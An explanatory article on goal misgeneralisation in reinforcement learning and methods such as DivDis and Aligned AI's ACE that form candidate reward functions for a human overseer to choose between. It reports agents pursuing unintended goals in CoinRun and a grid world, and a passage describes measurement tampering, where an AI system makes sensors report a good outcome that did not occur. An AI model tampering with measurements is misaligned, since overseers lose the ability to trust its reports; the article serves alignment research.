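# Asking a human to choose between candidate reward functions

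## How correct rewards can leave the goal undecided

Asking a human to choose between candidate reward functions is a technique from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Those rewards can all be correct and still fit more than one goal. The developers can then have the program form each goal that fits, show a person an example of each, and continue training with the one the person picks. The best-known demonstration is from the company Aligned AI. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a single choice between two options to distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right" in a simple video game.

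### The game and its two goals

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) originally built the game, also called CoinRun, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, to measure how well a trained player copes with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches any of the obstacles in between, which are either fixed (lava) or moving (monsters). The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

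In standard terms, the agent is the program that controls the character, and the environment is the level and the rules for how it responds to the agent's actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function gives a score to each situation or action, and training adjusts the agent's policy towards collecting the highest total score it can. The intended reward function expresses what the people training the agent want. In CoinRun, it gives a score only for getting the coin.

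Cobbe and colleagues tested their agents on new levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew the test levels from a different distribution. In their training levels the coin always sits at the right end, next to a wall, but in their test levels it lies at a random spot that the character can reach. Researchers call such a difference between training and later use a distribution shift. Armstrong and colleagues kept this arrangement and specified that the training levels are labelled environments, in which the agent receives its reward, while the test levels are unlabelled and give it no reward information.

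The reward function R0 gives 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level, and R1 gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin.

| Situation | R0 | R1 | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither at the right end nor at the coin | 0 | 0 | yes |
| At the right end, where the coin is | 1 | 1 | yes |
| At a coin somewhere else in the level | 0 | 1 | no |
| At the right end, with the coin somewhere else | 1 | 0 | no |

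R0 and R1 give the same scores on the training levels, because only the situations in the first two rows occur there. The rewards are correct. Someone who knew that the coin was the goal and labelled every training situation by hand would write down exactly the scores that R0 gives. The reward data therefore do not determine which candidate is the intended one, a problem called objective ambiguity. The last two rows are distinguishing situations, to which the candidates give clearly different scores, and they occur only once the coin has moved.

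### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that comes out of such training may be very good at pursuing the wrong candidate. The name for this is goal misgeneralisation, and Armstrong and colleagues define it as follows. Let $R$ be the intended reward function, $E$ the set of training environments and $E'$ the set of test environments. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises expected reward under $R$. A vertical bar restricts a policy to one set of environments. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is another reward function $R'$ such that

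$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}$$

$$\pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

The first line means that on the training levels the agent behaves like a maximiser of $R'$, and that a maximiser of $R'$ behaves like a maximiser of $R$ on those levels. The second means that on the test levels the agent still behaves like a maximiser of $R'$ but no longer like a maximiser of $R$. In CoinRun, $R$ is R1 and $R'$, called the behavioural objective, is R0. Under this definition, an agent "pursues" a goal if its actions fit the goal, whether or not it wants anything.

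The definition excludes incompetence, since an agent that ran into the first monster on every test level would resemble neither maximiser. It also excludes reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward function. In the cases the definition covers, the reward function is correct and the agent scores poorly on it.

But the definition depends heavily on the sign ≈, which has no threshold attached. An earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues has a similar gap. They require that the agent's path through a level be more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of unoptimised ones, and that its test reward be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they formalise goal-directedness but never specify what counts as low reward. This omission matters in CoinRun, where the trained agent's score does not look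 especially low.

### What the standard agent did

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels.

A character that crosses a level from left to right will often run into the coin on the way, even if its policy ignores coins. To measure how often this happens, the experimenters wrote a policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. This baseline got the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained policy.

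The gap is too large to be luck, since with 50,000 levels the sampling error on the agent's score is only about 0.2 points. But it may have nothing to do with the coin. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends will get further through each level and so pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues find this explanation plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

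The agent's behaviour is more informative. In one test level it went past the coin, reached the right wall and stayed there jumping, with the coin in view behind it. This makes no sense under R1, since the only reward in the level is a short way back. Under R0, the agent has already collected all the available reward, so it loses nothing by jumping at the wall.

One level is only anecdotal evidence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They replicated the result with a different training algorithm, then made the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as it did with the coin visible, as one would expect if it had been hitting coins by accident all along.

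Even "reach the right end" may not be quite accurate. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, their agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. "Keep moving right" fits this behavior better than "get to the wall". On the training levels, both goals coincide with getting the coin, so R0 and R1 are just two of a larger set of goals that fit those levels.

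The 59.13% is not directly comparable with the figures of Langosco and colleagues. They counted the levels in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and their baseline was how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by chance. Armstrong and colleagues counted coins collected and compared the count with that of their crude right-moving policy. They report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and thought the new scoring reasonable.

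### Why more of the same data does not help

None of this explains why training produced R0 when R1 fitted just as well. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural-network training to favor simple functions among those that fit the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), who are not the group that ran the invisible-coin test, showed how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Their networks relied on the digit alone. Scrambling the digits reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the vehicles made no difference.

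A natural hope is that enough data would overcome this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to see when it would. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, so that a learner picks the model $p$ with the smallest value of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode a label with $p$ instead of the true rule. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be models that predict reward according to R0 and R1. The extra cost of choosing $p_1$ is

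$$L(p_1) - L(p_0) + N\,[D(p_1) - D(p_0)]$$

More data can move the learner from a simple model to a complicated one, but only by way of the bracket, that is, only if the complicated model predicts better. On levels where the coin is always at the right end the two predict equally well. The bracket is zero and $N$ drops out. If R0 has the shorter description, it is the cheaper choice after a thousand levels and after a billion. (Marty and colleagues work on supervised learning, where a model predicts given labels, so carrying the argument over to CoinRun is an extrapolation. That "go right" is the simpler goal is likewise an inference from what agents learn, and not something read off a measured description length.)

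Much the same conclusion follows without any assumption about simplicity. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such a level never gives a training signal against the unintended goal. If a share α of the training levels distinguishes the goals, and rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, a policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so this policy counts as good enough if α is no larger than ε. If α is zero, it counts as good enough even when training is perfect.

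A different kind of data does help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. Other games may need more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games, and in two of them standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, the threshold was about 1%.

Developers who know what to vary and can supply correct rewards for the new levels should probably add such levels, but it can be hard to know what to vary. In the same 2022 paper as the invisible coin, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world with apples to collect (1 point each), monsters to avoid (a loss of 1 point on contact) and shields, each of which destroys one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so gathering shields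 was sensible. When episodes ran to 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields, which had never earned it points, neglecting the apples that were now the only thing worth collecting. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, so the missing variation was in episode length, which most people would not check first.

Correct rewards for the new situations may also be missing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal on the levels where the goals can be distinguished, but the unlabelled levels of CoinRun have none. For cases like this, Shah and colleagues mention the option of keeping all the reward functions that fit the training data and deferring to humans where those functions differ. Aligned AI's four-step procedure is similar, except that the human judges a whole reward function at once.

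1. Form the candidates. The agent trains on labelled levels and then explores unlabelled ones. An algorithm, in Aligned AI's case the proprietary ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses both sets of data to produce reward functions that agree on the first and come apart on the second.
2. Show examples. The overseer, meaning the human who answers the agent's question, sees one image that scores high under each candidate.
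3. Take the answer. The overseer picks the image that shows what the agent should be achieving, and this selects the candidate behind it. In CoinRun that is R1.
4. Retrain. The agent trains again, this time on the unlabelled levels, and the chosen candidate supplies the rewards that the environment does not.

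## How an agent forms several candidate reward functions

A reward function that gives 1 in some situations and 0 in all others is a classifier that sorts situations into rewarded and unrewarded ones. To form candidate reward functions, an agent therefore has to train several classifiers that agree on the labelled situations but disagree on some new ones. The most detailed evidence on how to do this comes from image classification, where it is fairly easy to check which feature a classifier has learned.

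### Why separately trained networks end up alike

Training the same kind of network many times from different random starting points rarely produces both R0 and R1, because simplicity bias affects every run. If "go to the right" is easier to learn than "get the coin", it is easier in every run, so the runs mostly produce near-copies of the same solution.

Choosing between two candidates helps little if they are nearly the same. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. In their labelled pictures, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier could get every label right using only the background. They then tested on all four combinations of bird and background and reported the accuracy on the worst one, where guessing would give 50%. A pair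 of separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%.

An earlier method by Damien Teney and colleagues trains the networks to differ by penalising pairs whose input gradients line up. Input gradients measure how much the output changes when a given part of the input changes, so the penalty makes different networks rely on different parts of the picture. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, the method scored 33.4% on the birds, no better than the plain pair. That may be a harsh test, since it allowed only two networks and the method has done best with far larger collections, of up to 96.

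### What unlabelled data contribute

Unlabelled pictures can show where candidates differ, but not which candidate is right. Lee and colleagues start from the set of all functions whose average error on the labelled distribution is at most some small ε. This set is enormous, and its members differ mostly on inputs that will never occur. The researchers then treat two functions as the same if both give the same output on every unlabelled example. With $n$ unlabelled pictures and two possible labels, at most $2^n$ distinct candidates remain. That is still a very large number, but any two candidates now differ on at least one picture that the classifier may have to label.

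The unlabelled data also determine which differences between features matter. Stuart Armstrong, one of the CoinRun experimenters, gives an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview. The labelled pictures show one handwritten digit above another, and both digits are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit is enough to classify the picture, so there are hundreds of usable features. Armstrong describes the idea that there are only two as a human judgment about which features matter. If the unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead show digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, a different set of candidates will classify the pictures differently from one another.

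### DivDis: fit the labels, then make the predictions independent

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". It uses one neural network, whose shared body turns a picture into a list of features. Several small output layers, called heads, each make their own prediction from those features, and each head serves as one candidate. Training minimises a sum of three terms.

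The first term, the standard cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)$, trains each head $f_i$ to match the labels. It is small when the head gives high probability to the correct label of each labelled picture.

The second term, which Lee and colleagues compute on the unlabelled pictures, separates the heads. Write $\hat y_i$ for the prediction of head $i$. The penalty for a pair of heads is the mutual information between their predictions:

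$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads were unrelated. The penalty is zero if knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's.

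Rewarding the heads for disagreeing has a problem, though it may seem simpler. The problem is clear in Lee and colleagues' running example, a classifier for cows and camels. The labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show all four combinations of animal and background equally often, and one head has already learned to classify by background.

| Unlabelled picture | Animal head | Background head | Opposite of the background head |
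|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel |

The animal head disagrees with the background head on two pictures out of four. The last column disagrees on all four, so it would score better under a loss that counted disagreements, even though it depends entirely on the background. Training on the labelled data discourages this column, because it gets the ordinary cow on grass wrong. But a flexible network can follow one rule on the labelled pictures and the opposite rule on the unlabelled ones if the two sets differ in any detectable way, such as the camera used.

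Mutual information handles this case correctly. Between the animal head and the background head, each of the four possible pairs of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, just as with two unrelated coin tosses, so the penalty is 0. Between the background head and its opposite, only two pairs occur, each half of the time, and the penalty is

$$2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1\ \text{bit}.$$

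Two identical heads would also get a penalty of 1 bit, so the loss treats a function and its exact opposite as copies of each other.

This leaves a loophole. A head that answers "camel" for every unlabelled picture has zero mutual information with any other head. Lee and colleagues close it with a third term, a regulariser that compares each head's overall mix of answers with an expected mix $p(y)$, which developers can usually copy from the labelled data:

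$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The full loss is then

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)\Big]$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. In a toy problem with points on a plane, both heads first learned roughly what an ordinary network learns. They separated only after about 100 training iterations, when the labelled data already fitted well. A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

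On the birds, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination, compared with 34.8% for the separately trained pair. It scored 77.5% without the regulariser, a difference within the spread between runs, so the regulariser may matter less than the mutual-information penalty. DivDis also scored over 75% on the stacked digits and vehicles from the simplicity-bias experiments when judged by the vehicle, while ordinary training did no better than guessing.

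The gain was much smaller on real chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung in that data set already have a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, so a classifier can score well by detecting the tube. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. The gain was probably smaller in part because real features are rarely as easy to separate as a bird and its background.

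### Picking one of the heads

To choose between heads that differ, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by the total distance between the heads' predictions, ask for the true labels of the top few, and keep the head that predicts the most labels correctly. They ask for 16 labels by default. For the digits and vehicles, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, compared with about 32 when pictures were chosen at random. They also showed that a person could sometimes choose without new labels by looking at a heat map of the image regions that each head relies on.

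With 4 labels, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. One retrained the whole network with the extra pictures included, and the other retrained only its last layer. Both have to learn the right feature from the extra labels, whereas DivDis has already learned it from the unlabelled pictures and needs the labels only to identify the right head.

An appendix to the paper gives a guarantee for randomly chosen labels. Let there be $N$ heads, and let Δ be the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With $m$ labels, the measured error of any one head is off by more than Δ/2 with probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no head is off by that much, the best head comes out on top. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $N$ heads and setting the total to δ gives

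$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of picking the wrong one, the bound is 36 labels. Four heads need only 41, but reducing the gap to 0.1 raises the number for two heads to 877. The bound is pessimistic for DivDis as normally used, because it assumes random pictures, and labeling the many pictures on which the heads agree doesn't help choose between them. If there are only two possible labels, one of two heads that disagree on a picture must be right about it, so if one head is always right, a single label on such a picture identifies it. The bound also assumes that the labels are correct, and it applies only to finding the best available head, which may still be poor.

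### Aligned AI's image tests

Before CoinRun, Aligned AI worked on the same problem in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which introduced HappyFaces, a set of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled picture shows. The developers might have wanted either classifier, depending on whether they were building an emotion detector or a text reader.

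The benchmark varies the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled pictures in which word and expression conflict. A low mix rate is more realistic, since the situations that separate two goals may be rare, but it is also harder. The cow and camel example shows why it is hard for DivDis. If only 10% of the unlabelled pictures show an animal on the wrong background, the animal head and the background head agree on the other 90%, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The loss therefore penalises the correct pair of candidates, and training may move to a pair that is more independent but less meaningful.

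Aligned AI reported that its method reached 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These figures look less impressive against a floor of about 75%, rather than 50%. The floor is that high because two copies of a perfect word reader would get all the words and half of the expressions right.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe a less formal test in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had really learned to detect the weather. They fine-tuned an image classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests without tanks. It separated these perfectly, but it sorted more varied pictures by brightness. Their algorithm found a second candidate, and they then looked for the pictures on which the two candidates disagreed most. A person could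 tell from just the two most extreme pictures that one candidate detected brightness and the other detected tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked for technical details was told they would come in a later paper.

### What is public about ACE

In the later CoinRun paper, Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE algorithm almost as briefly. They call it proprietary and say that it uses unlabelled data and diversification and works with any kind of model. Each data point it receives consists of the last two frames of the game, because a single frame does not show how the character is moving. A bar across the top encodes the action taken as a shade of grey. After training on the labelled levels, the agent explored 50 unlabelled ones, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. This gave at most 2,500 time steps, compared with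 200 million in the standard agent's training. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the labelled levels and produced two candidate reward functions, R0 and R1.

The paper does not give the loss function or the network that computed the candidates. It also does not report how many of the 50 levels contained a distinguishing situation, or whether ACE produced the same two candidates every time. An outsider could not have repeated the experiment from this description.

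*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) closed much of the gap two years later by publishing a loss function under the same name, marked "patent pending". Like DivDis, it trains several heads to fit the labelled data, but it separates them differently on the unlabelled data.

The developers first set a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose that they have 200 unlabelled pictures of cows and camels and a bound of 0.1, so they expect the right candidates to disagree on at least 20 pictures, 10 in each direction. For every picture, the algorithm multiplies the first head's probability of "cow" by the second head's probability of "camel". It takes the 10 pictures with the highest product, and on those it trains the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel". It does the same in the other direction and leaves the remaining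 pictures alone. Then it recalculates the products and repeats. With 0 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", the loss on the unlabelled data is

$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,f_1)+\ell(1\mid x,f_2)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,f_1)+\ell(0\mid x,f_2)\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of pictures taken in each direction, $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two groups of pictures, and $\ell$ is the penalty for giving a label low probability. In practice, the bound starts at zero and rises during training. Small accidental differences between the heads grow into large ones, but only on the pictures where the heads already differed most.

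The correct pair of candidates has zero loss whenever the bounds are no higher than the true rates of disagreement. With DivDis, the correct pair has zero loss only if the candidates are statistically independent on the unlabelled data. Another published method maximises disagreement, so the correct pair has zero loss only if the candidates disagree on every picture.

Daniels and colleagues compared these methods on six sets of images and text. At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. On the original Waterbirds data, where a few labelled pictures break the pattern, ACE and DivDis were about equally good at recognising birds (92.8% and 91.0%). But ACE's other head recognised backgrounds 90.7% of the time, and DivDis's only 72.9%. This difference matters when a human chooses between the candidates,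 because a muddled wrong candidate can produce a muddled example, and the overseer may not see what the options are.

ACE was also tested on measurement tampering, which is closer to the concern about reward functions. In measurement tampering, an AI system can make the sensors report a good outcome when the real outcome is bad. The candidates "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" both fit all the trusted data. In this benchmark, they disagree only when the sensors report a good outcome and the real outcome is bad. The experimenters therefore knew in advance that they wanted the head that answers "bad" when the heads disagree, and did not need to ask a human to choose. ACE came within 1% of the best specialised method on one of two data sets, and on the other it did worse than that method but much better than the baselines.

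The accuracies leave out any error in selecting a head, because the experimenters used the true test labels to decide which head stood for which concept. They also admit that the method is sensitive to the bound and that their rule for setting it is somewhat ad hoc. They try many bounds and keep the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data, but they knew the true mix rates when they chose the threshold. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and two of the authors work there.

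The experiments used classifiers, not CoinRun, so they do not establish that this loss would find R0 and R1. The settings, at least, would have to change. Most frames of a CoinRun level show the character somewhere in the middle, where both candidates give 0, so a bound of 0.1 would probably be far too high.

### How a set of candidates can be inadequate

The most basic failure occurs when two candidates agree on every unlabelled example, because none of these methods can then distinguish them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often a misleading feature agreed with the true one in the unlabelled data. As the agreement approached 100%, accuracy fell to chance.

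CoinRun's ordinary levels don't distinguish "reach the right end" from "keep moving right", so R0 stands for both. This is harmless because both are wrong. It would be more serious if R1 covered both "get the coin" and "touch anything round and yellow", because the overseer would then approve the two together. An agent that gathers its own unlabelled data can also explore too narrowly and miss a situation that would distinguish two reward functions.

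Too many distinguishing situations can also be a problem. If the unlabelled pictures show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal head and the background head are exact opposites on them, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the worst possible score. Benoit and colleagues worked this out for points on a plane, where the misleading feature is height and the true one is horizontal position. In a version of DivDis that trains the heads one after another, the second head found the true feature when the unlabelled data were balanced, but learned a diagonal line that depends on both features when they always conflicted. The method that maximises disagreement found the true feature when the features always conflicted, but on balanced data its second head was the exact opposite of the first. On pictures of digits and vehicles, the wrong kind of unlabelled data lowered either method's accuracy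 by up to 30 percentage points.

Mixed candidates like that diagonal are a danger in CoinRun too. Two kinds of situation distinguish the candidates there (the coin without the right end, and the right end without the coin). Each can get a score of 0 or 1, so four candidates fit the labelled levels perfectly. Two of them are R0 and R1. The third gives a reward only when the coin and the right end coincide, so it never gives any once the coin has moved away from the end. The fourth gives a reward for either. An overseer who sees one high-scoring image from the fourth could easily mistake that candidate for R0 or R1, depending on the image.

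Developers may also provide too few heads. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph), any one of which was enough to predict the label. They scored each feature by the head that tracked it best.

| Feature | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
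| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Two heads cannot represent four features, and their scores reflect this. Four heads also failed to find the photograph. Teney and colleagues' gradient method, using 16 separate networks, reached 58.4% on the photograph, where guessing gives 50%. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, the method found only the digit.

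Developers also cannot rely on adding heads until one is right, because there are too many ways for heads to disagree. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of almost twice as many candidates as there are test examples can meet every diversity requirement, with each pair disagreeing on at least half of the examples, while no candidate does better than guessing. In their experiments, going from two candidates to five brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse as the number of heads rose to 64. Computation is another limit, at least for methods that train a separate network for each candidate. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, cite the computation needed to train models to disagree on supplied examples as one reason to look for alternatives.

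These methods work only because the network is already biased towards sensible features. Benoit and colleagues found that this bias depends heavily on the network's design and earlier training. The second-best network scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower than the best, and no network was best on both of their data sets. Performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did not predict which networks would do well.

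Even a perfect overseer cannot choose the intended goal if it is missing from the set. Benoit and colleagues gave every method a selector that always picks the best available candidate. When DivDis used its second-best network, the chosen candidate still scored only about 50% on the worst combination of bird and background, whether the set had two candidates or five. This problem cannot be detected from the labelled data, because every candidate fits them.

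## Which examples to show the overseer

In CoinRun, the question is a pair of images, one for each candidate, and the overseer must say which shows high reward. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent "could" present the images this way and that a human "would" pick the one for R1, but they report no user study. The assumption seems safe for a game this simple, but it depends on the images. A bad pair can make the answer useless or give it a meaning the overseer didn't intend.

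### Why show outcomes instead of formulas

A neural network that computes a reward function is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it rewards coins. Short formulas are hard to judge too. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) considers robots whose goals are weighted sums of a few features, such as a car's speed, its heading and its distance from another car. People find it difficult to specify the weights, but they can watch two drives and say which they prefer.

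Weights can mislead even someone who understands them. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The weights varied smoothly, but the quality of the resulting drives took only a few distinct values, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. The researchers then checked which errors in one traffic situation predicted bad driving in others. Errors in the path had a correlation of 0.92 with performance in the other situations, and errors in the weights only 0.28, so a person who compares drives is probably looking at the more useful evidence. But for another robot, which had to cross an environment with areas marked as desirable or undesirable, neither kind of error predicted performance on new routes, since a path gives no information about the areas it does not enter.

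### Largest difference instead of highest score

An agent that simply shows the highest-scoring example for each candidate can waste its question. Consider three pictures from CoinRun:

| Picture | R0 | R1 | R0 − R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: at a coin by the right wall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: at the right wall, coin elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: at a coin in mid-level | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Picture A has the top score under both candidates, so the agent may show A twice and learn nothing from the answer. The problem is likely to be worse with real candidates, because a trained network gives scores like 0.97 instead of exact ones and zeros. Every rewarded situation in training looked like A, so if the networks are more confident about familiar situations, and give A 0.99 but B and C only 0.9, then A has the highest score under both with no tie.

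Showing A and C is not good enough either. An overseer who wants the character to reach the right end would pick A, but one who wants the character to reach the coin would have no reason to prefer either picture, because the character reaches it in both.

A better rule follows from asking how strongly each kind of overseer would prefer "their" picture. Let $x$ be the picture shown for R0 and $y$ the picture shown for R1. An overseer who has R0 in mind prefers $x$ by a margin of $R_0(x)-R_0(y)$, and one who has R1 in mind prefers $y$ by $R_1(y)-R_1(x)$. The two margins add up to

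$$[R_0(x)-R_1(x)]+[R_1(y)-R_0(y)]$$

The first bracket depends only on $x$ and the second only on $y$, so the agent can choose the two pictures separately. For R0 it chooses the picture with the largest value of R0 − R1, and for R1 the picture with the largest value of R1 − R0. In the table these are B and C, and each overseer then prefers the correct picture by one point.

When the candidates use different scales, the sum of the margins can be large even for a pair that doesn't distinguish them. If R0 gives 1 point to $x$ and 2 to $y$, while R1 gives 0 to $x$ and 10 to $y$, the margins add up to 9, yet both overseers prefer $y$. It is safer to put the candidates on the same scale and maximise the smaller margin. In CoinRun both candidates already run from 0 to 1, so maximising the sum works.

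DivDis and the tank-detector test picked pictures by much the same rule. Armstrong and colleagues describe their CoinRun images only as "indicative images of high scores" and do not explain how the agent chose them.

### When the pictures differ in some other way

B and C differ in where the character is and whether it has reached the coin. Suppose C also has a monster standing next to the coin, as can easily happen in CoinRun. An overseer who thinks the character should stay out of danger might then pick B. The agent would select R0, even though the overseer picked B because of the monster.

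The mistake can't be detected from the answer. The overseer was honest and saw everything in the picture, but may not have known that a level ends as soon as the character gets the coin, after which the monster no longer matters. The score-difference rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because both candidates ignore monsters, so C has the same scores with or without one.

One remedy is to choose, from the pairs with a large score difference, the pair whose pictures are otherwise most alike. Ideally both pictures would show the same level at the same moment, with only the character moved. Another remedy is to ask twice, with the monster by the coin the first time and by the wall the second. Someone who wants the coin or the right end will pick the same place both times, while someone who only cares about monsters will switch.

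A single example can also separate several features at once. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built Socrates, a tool that works out which of many possible computer programs a user wants. In their running example, a user named Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and supplies one edited photo, in which she is blonde and smiling. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde, would have produced the same result.

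Socrates describes an imaginary photo in which these features come apart. Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left, but not blonde. Person Y is blonde, but neither smiling nor on the far left. The user says who should remain unblurred:

| Answer | Rule that it fits |
|---|---|
| Only Alice | keep Alice's face |
| Alice and X | keep smiling faces |
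| Alice and Y | keep blonde people's faces |
| None of the above | for example, keep the leftmost face |

To find such a question, the tool looks for situations in which as many pairs of programs as possible behave differently, and groups the programs by what they would do. It tries to make the groups equal in size, so that any answer rules out a large share of the programs. It also penalises complicated descriptions, because even a question that separates all the programs is useless if the user can't understand it.

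The last answer is an advantage over the CoinRun question, where the overseer has to pick B or C even if they think that reaching the coin and reaching the right end are equally good, or that only doing both deserves a reward. The agent would then treat that pick as support for R0 or R1.

### Maximum-regret questions

Still pictures leave out how the character got there and what it will do next. Wilde and colleagues show whole paths instead, and only paths that are the best possible under some candidate. In their setting a candidate is a set of weights $w$. A path $P$ has features $\phi(P)$, and its cost is

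$$c(P,w)=\phi(P)\,w$$

Write $c^*(w)$ for the lowest cost that any path can achieve under $w$. Let $P$ be the best path under the weights $w^P$, and $Q$ the best path under $w^Q$. The regret of $P$ under $w^Q$ is the ratio

$$r(w^P,w^Q)=\frac{c(P,w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}$$

The regret is the cost of path $P$ to a user with weights $w^Q$, divided by the lowest cost possible for that user. A regret of 1 means no loss, and a regret of 2 means that the mistake doubles the cost. Either candidate could be right, so the robot adds the regret in both directions to get the symmetric regret, $r(w^P,w^Q)+r(w^Q,w^P)$. It then asks about the pair of paths with the largest symmetric regret.

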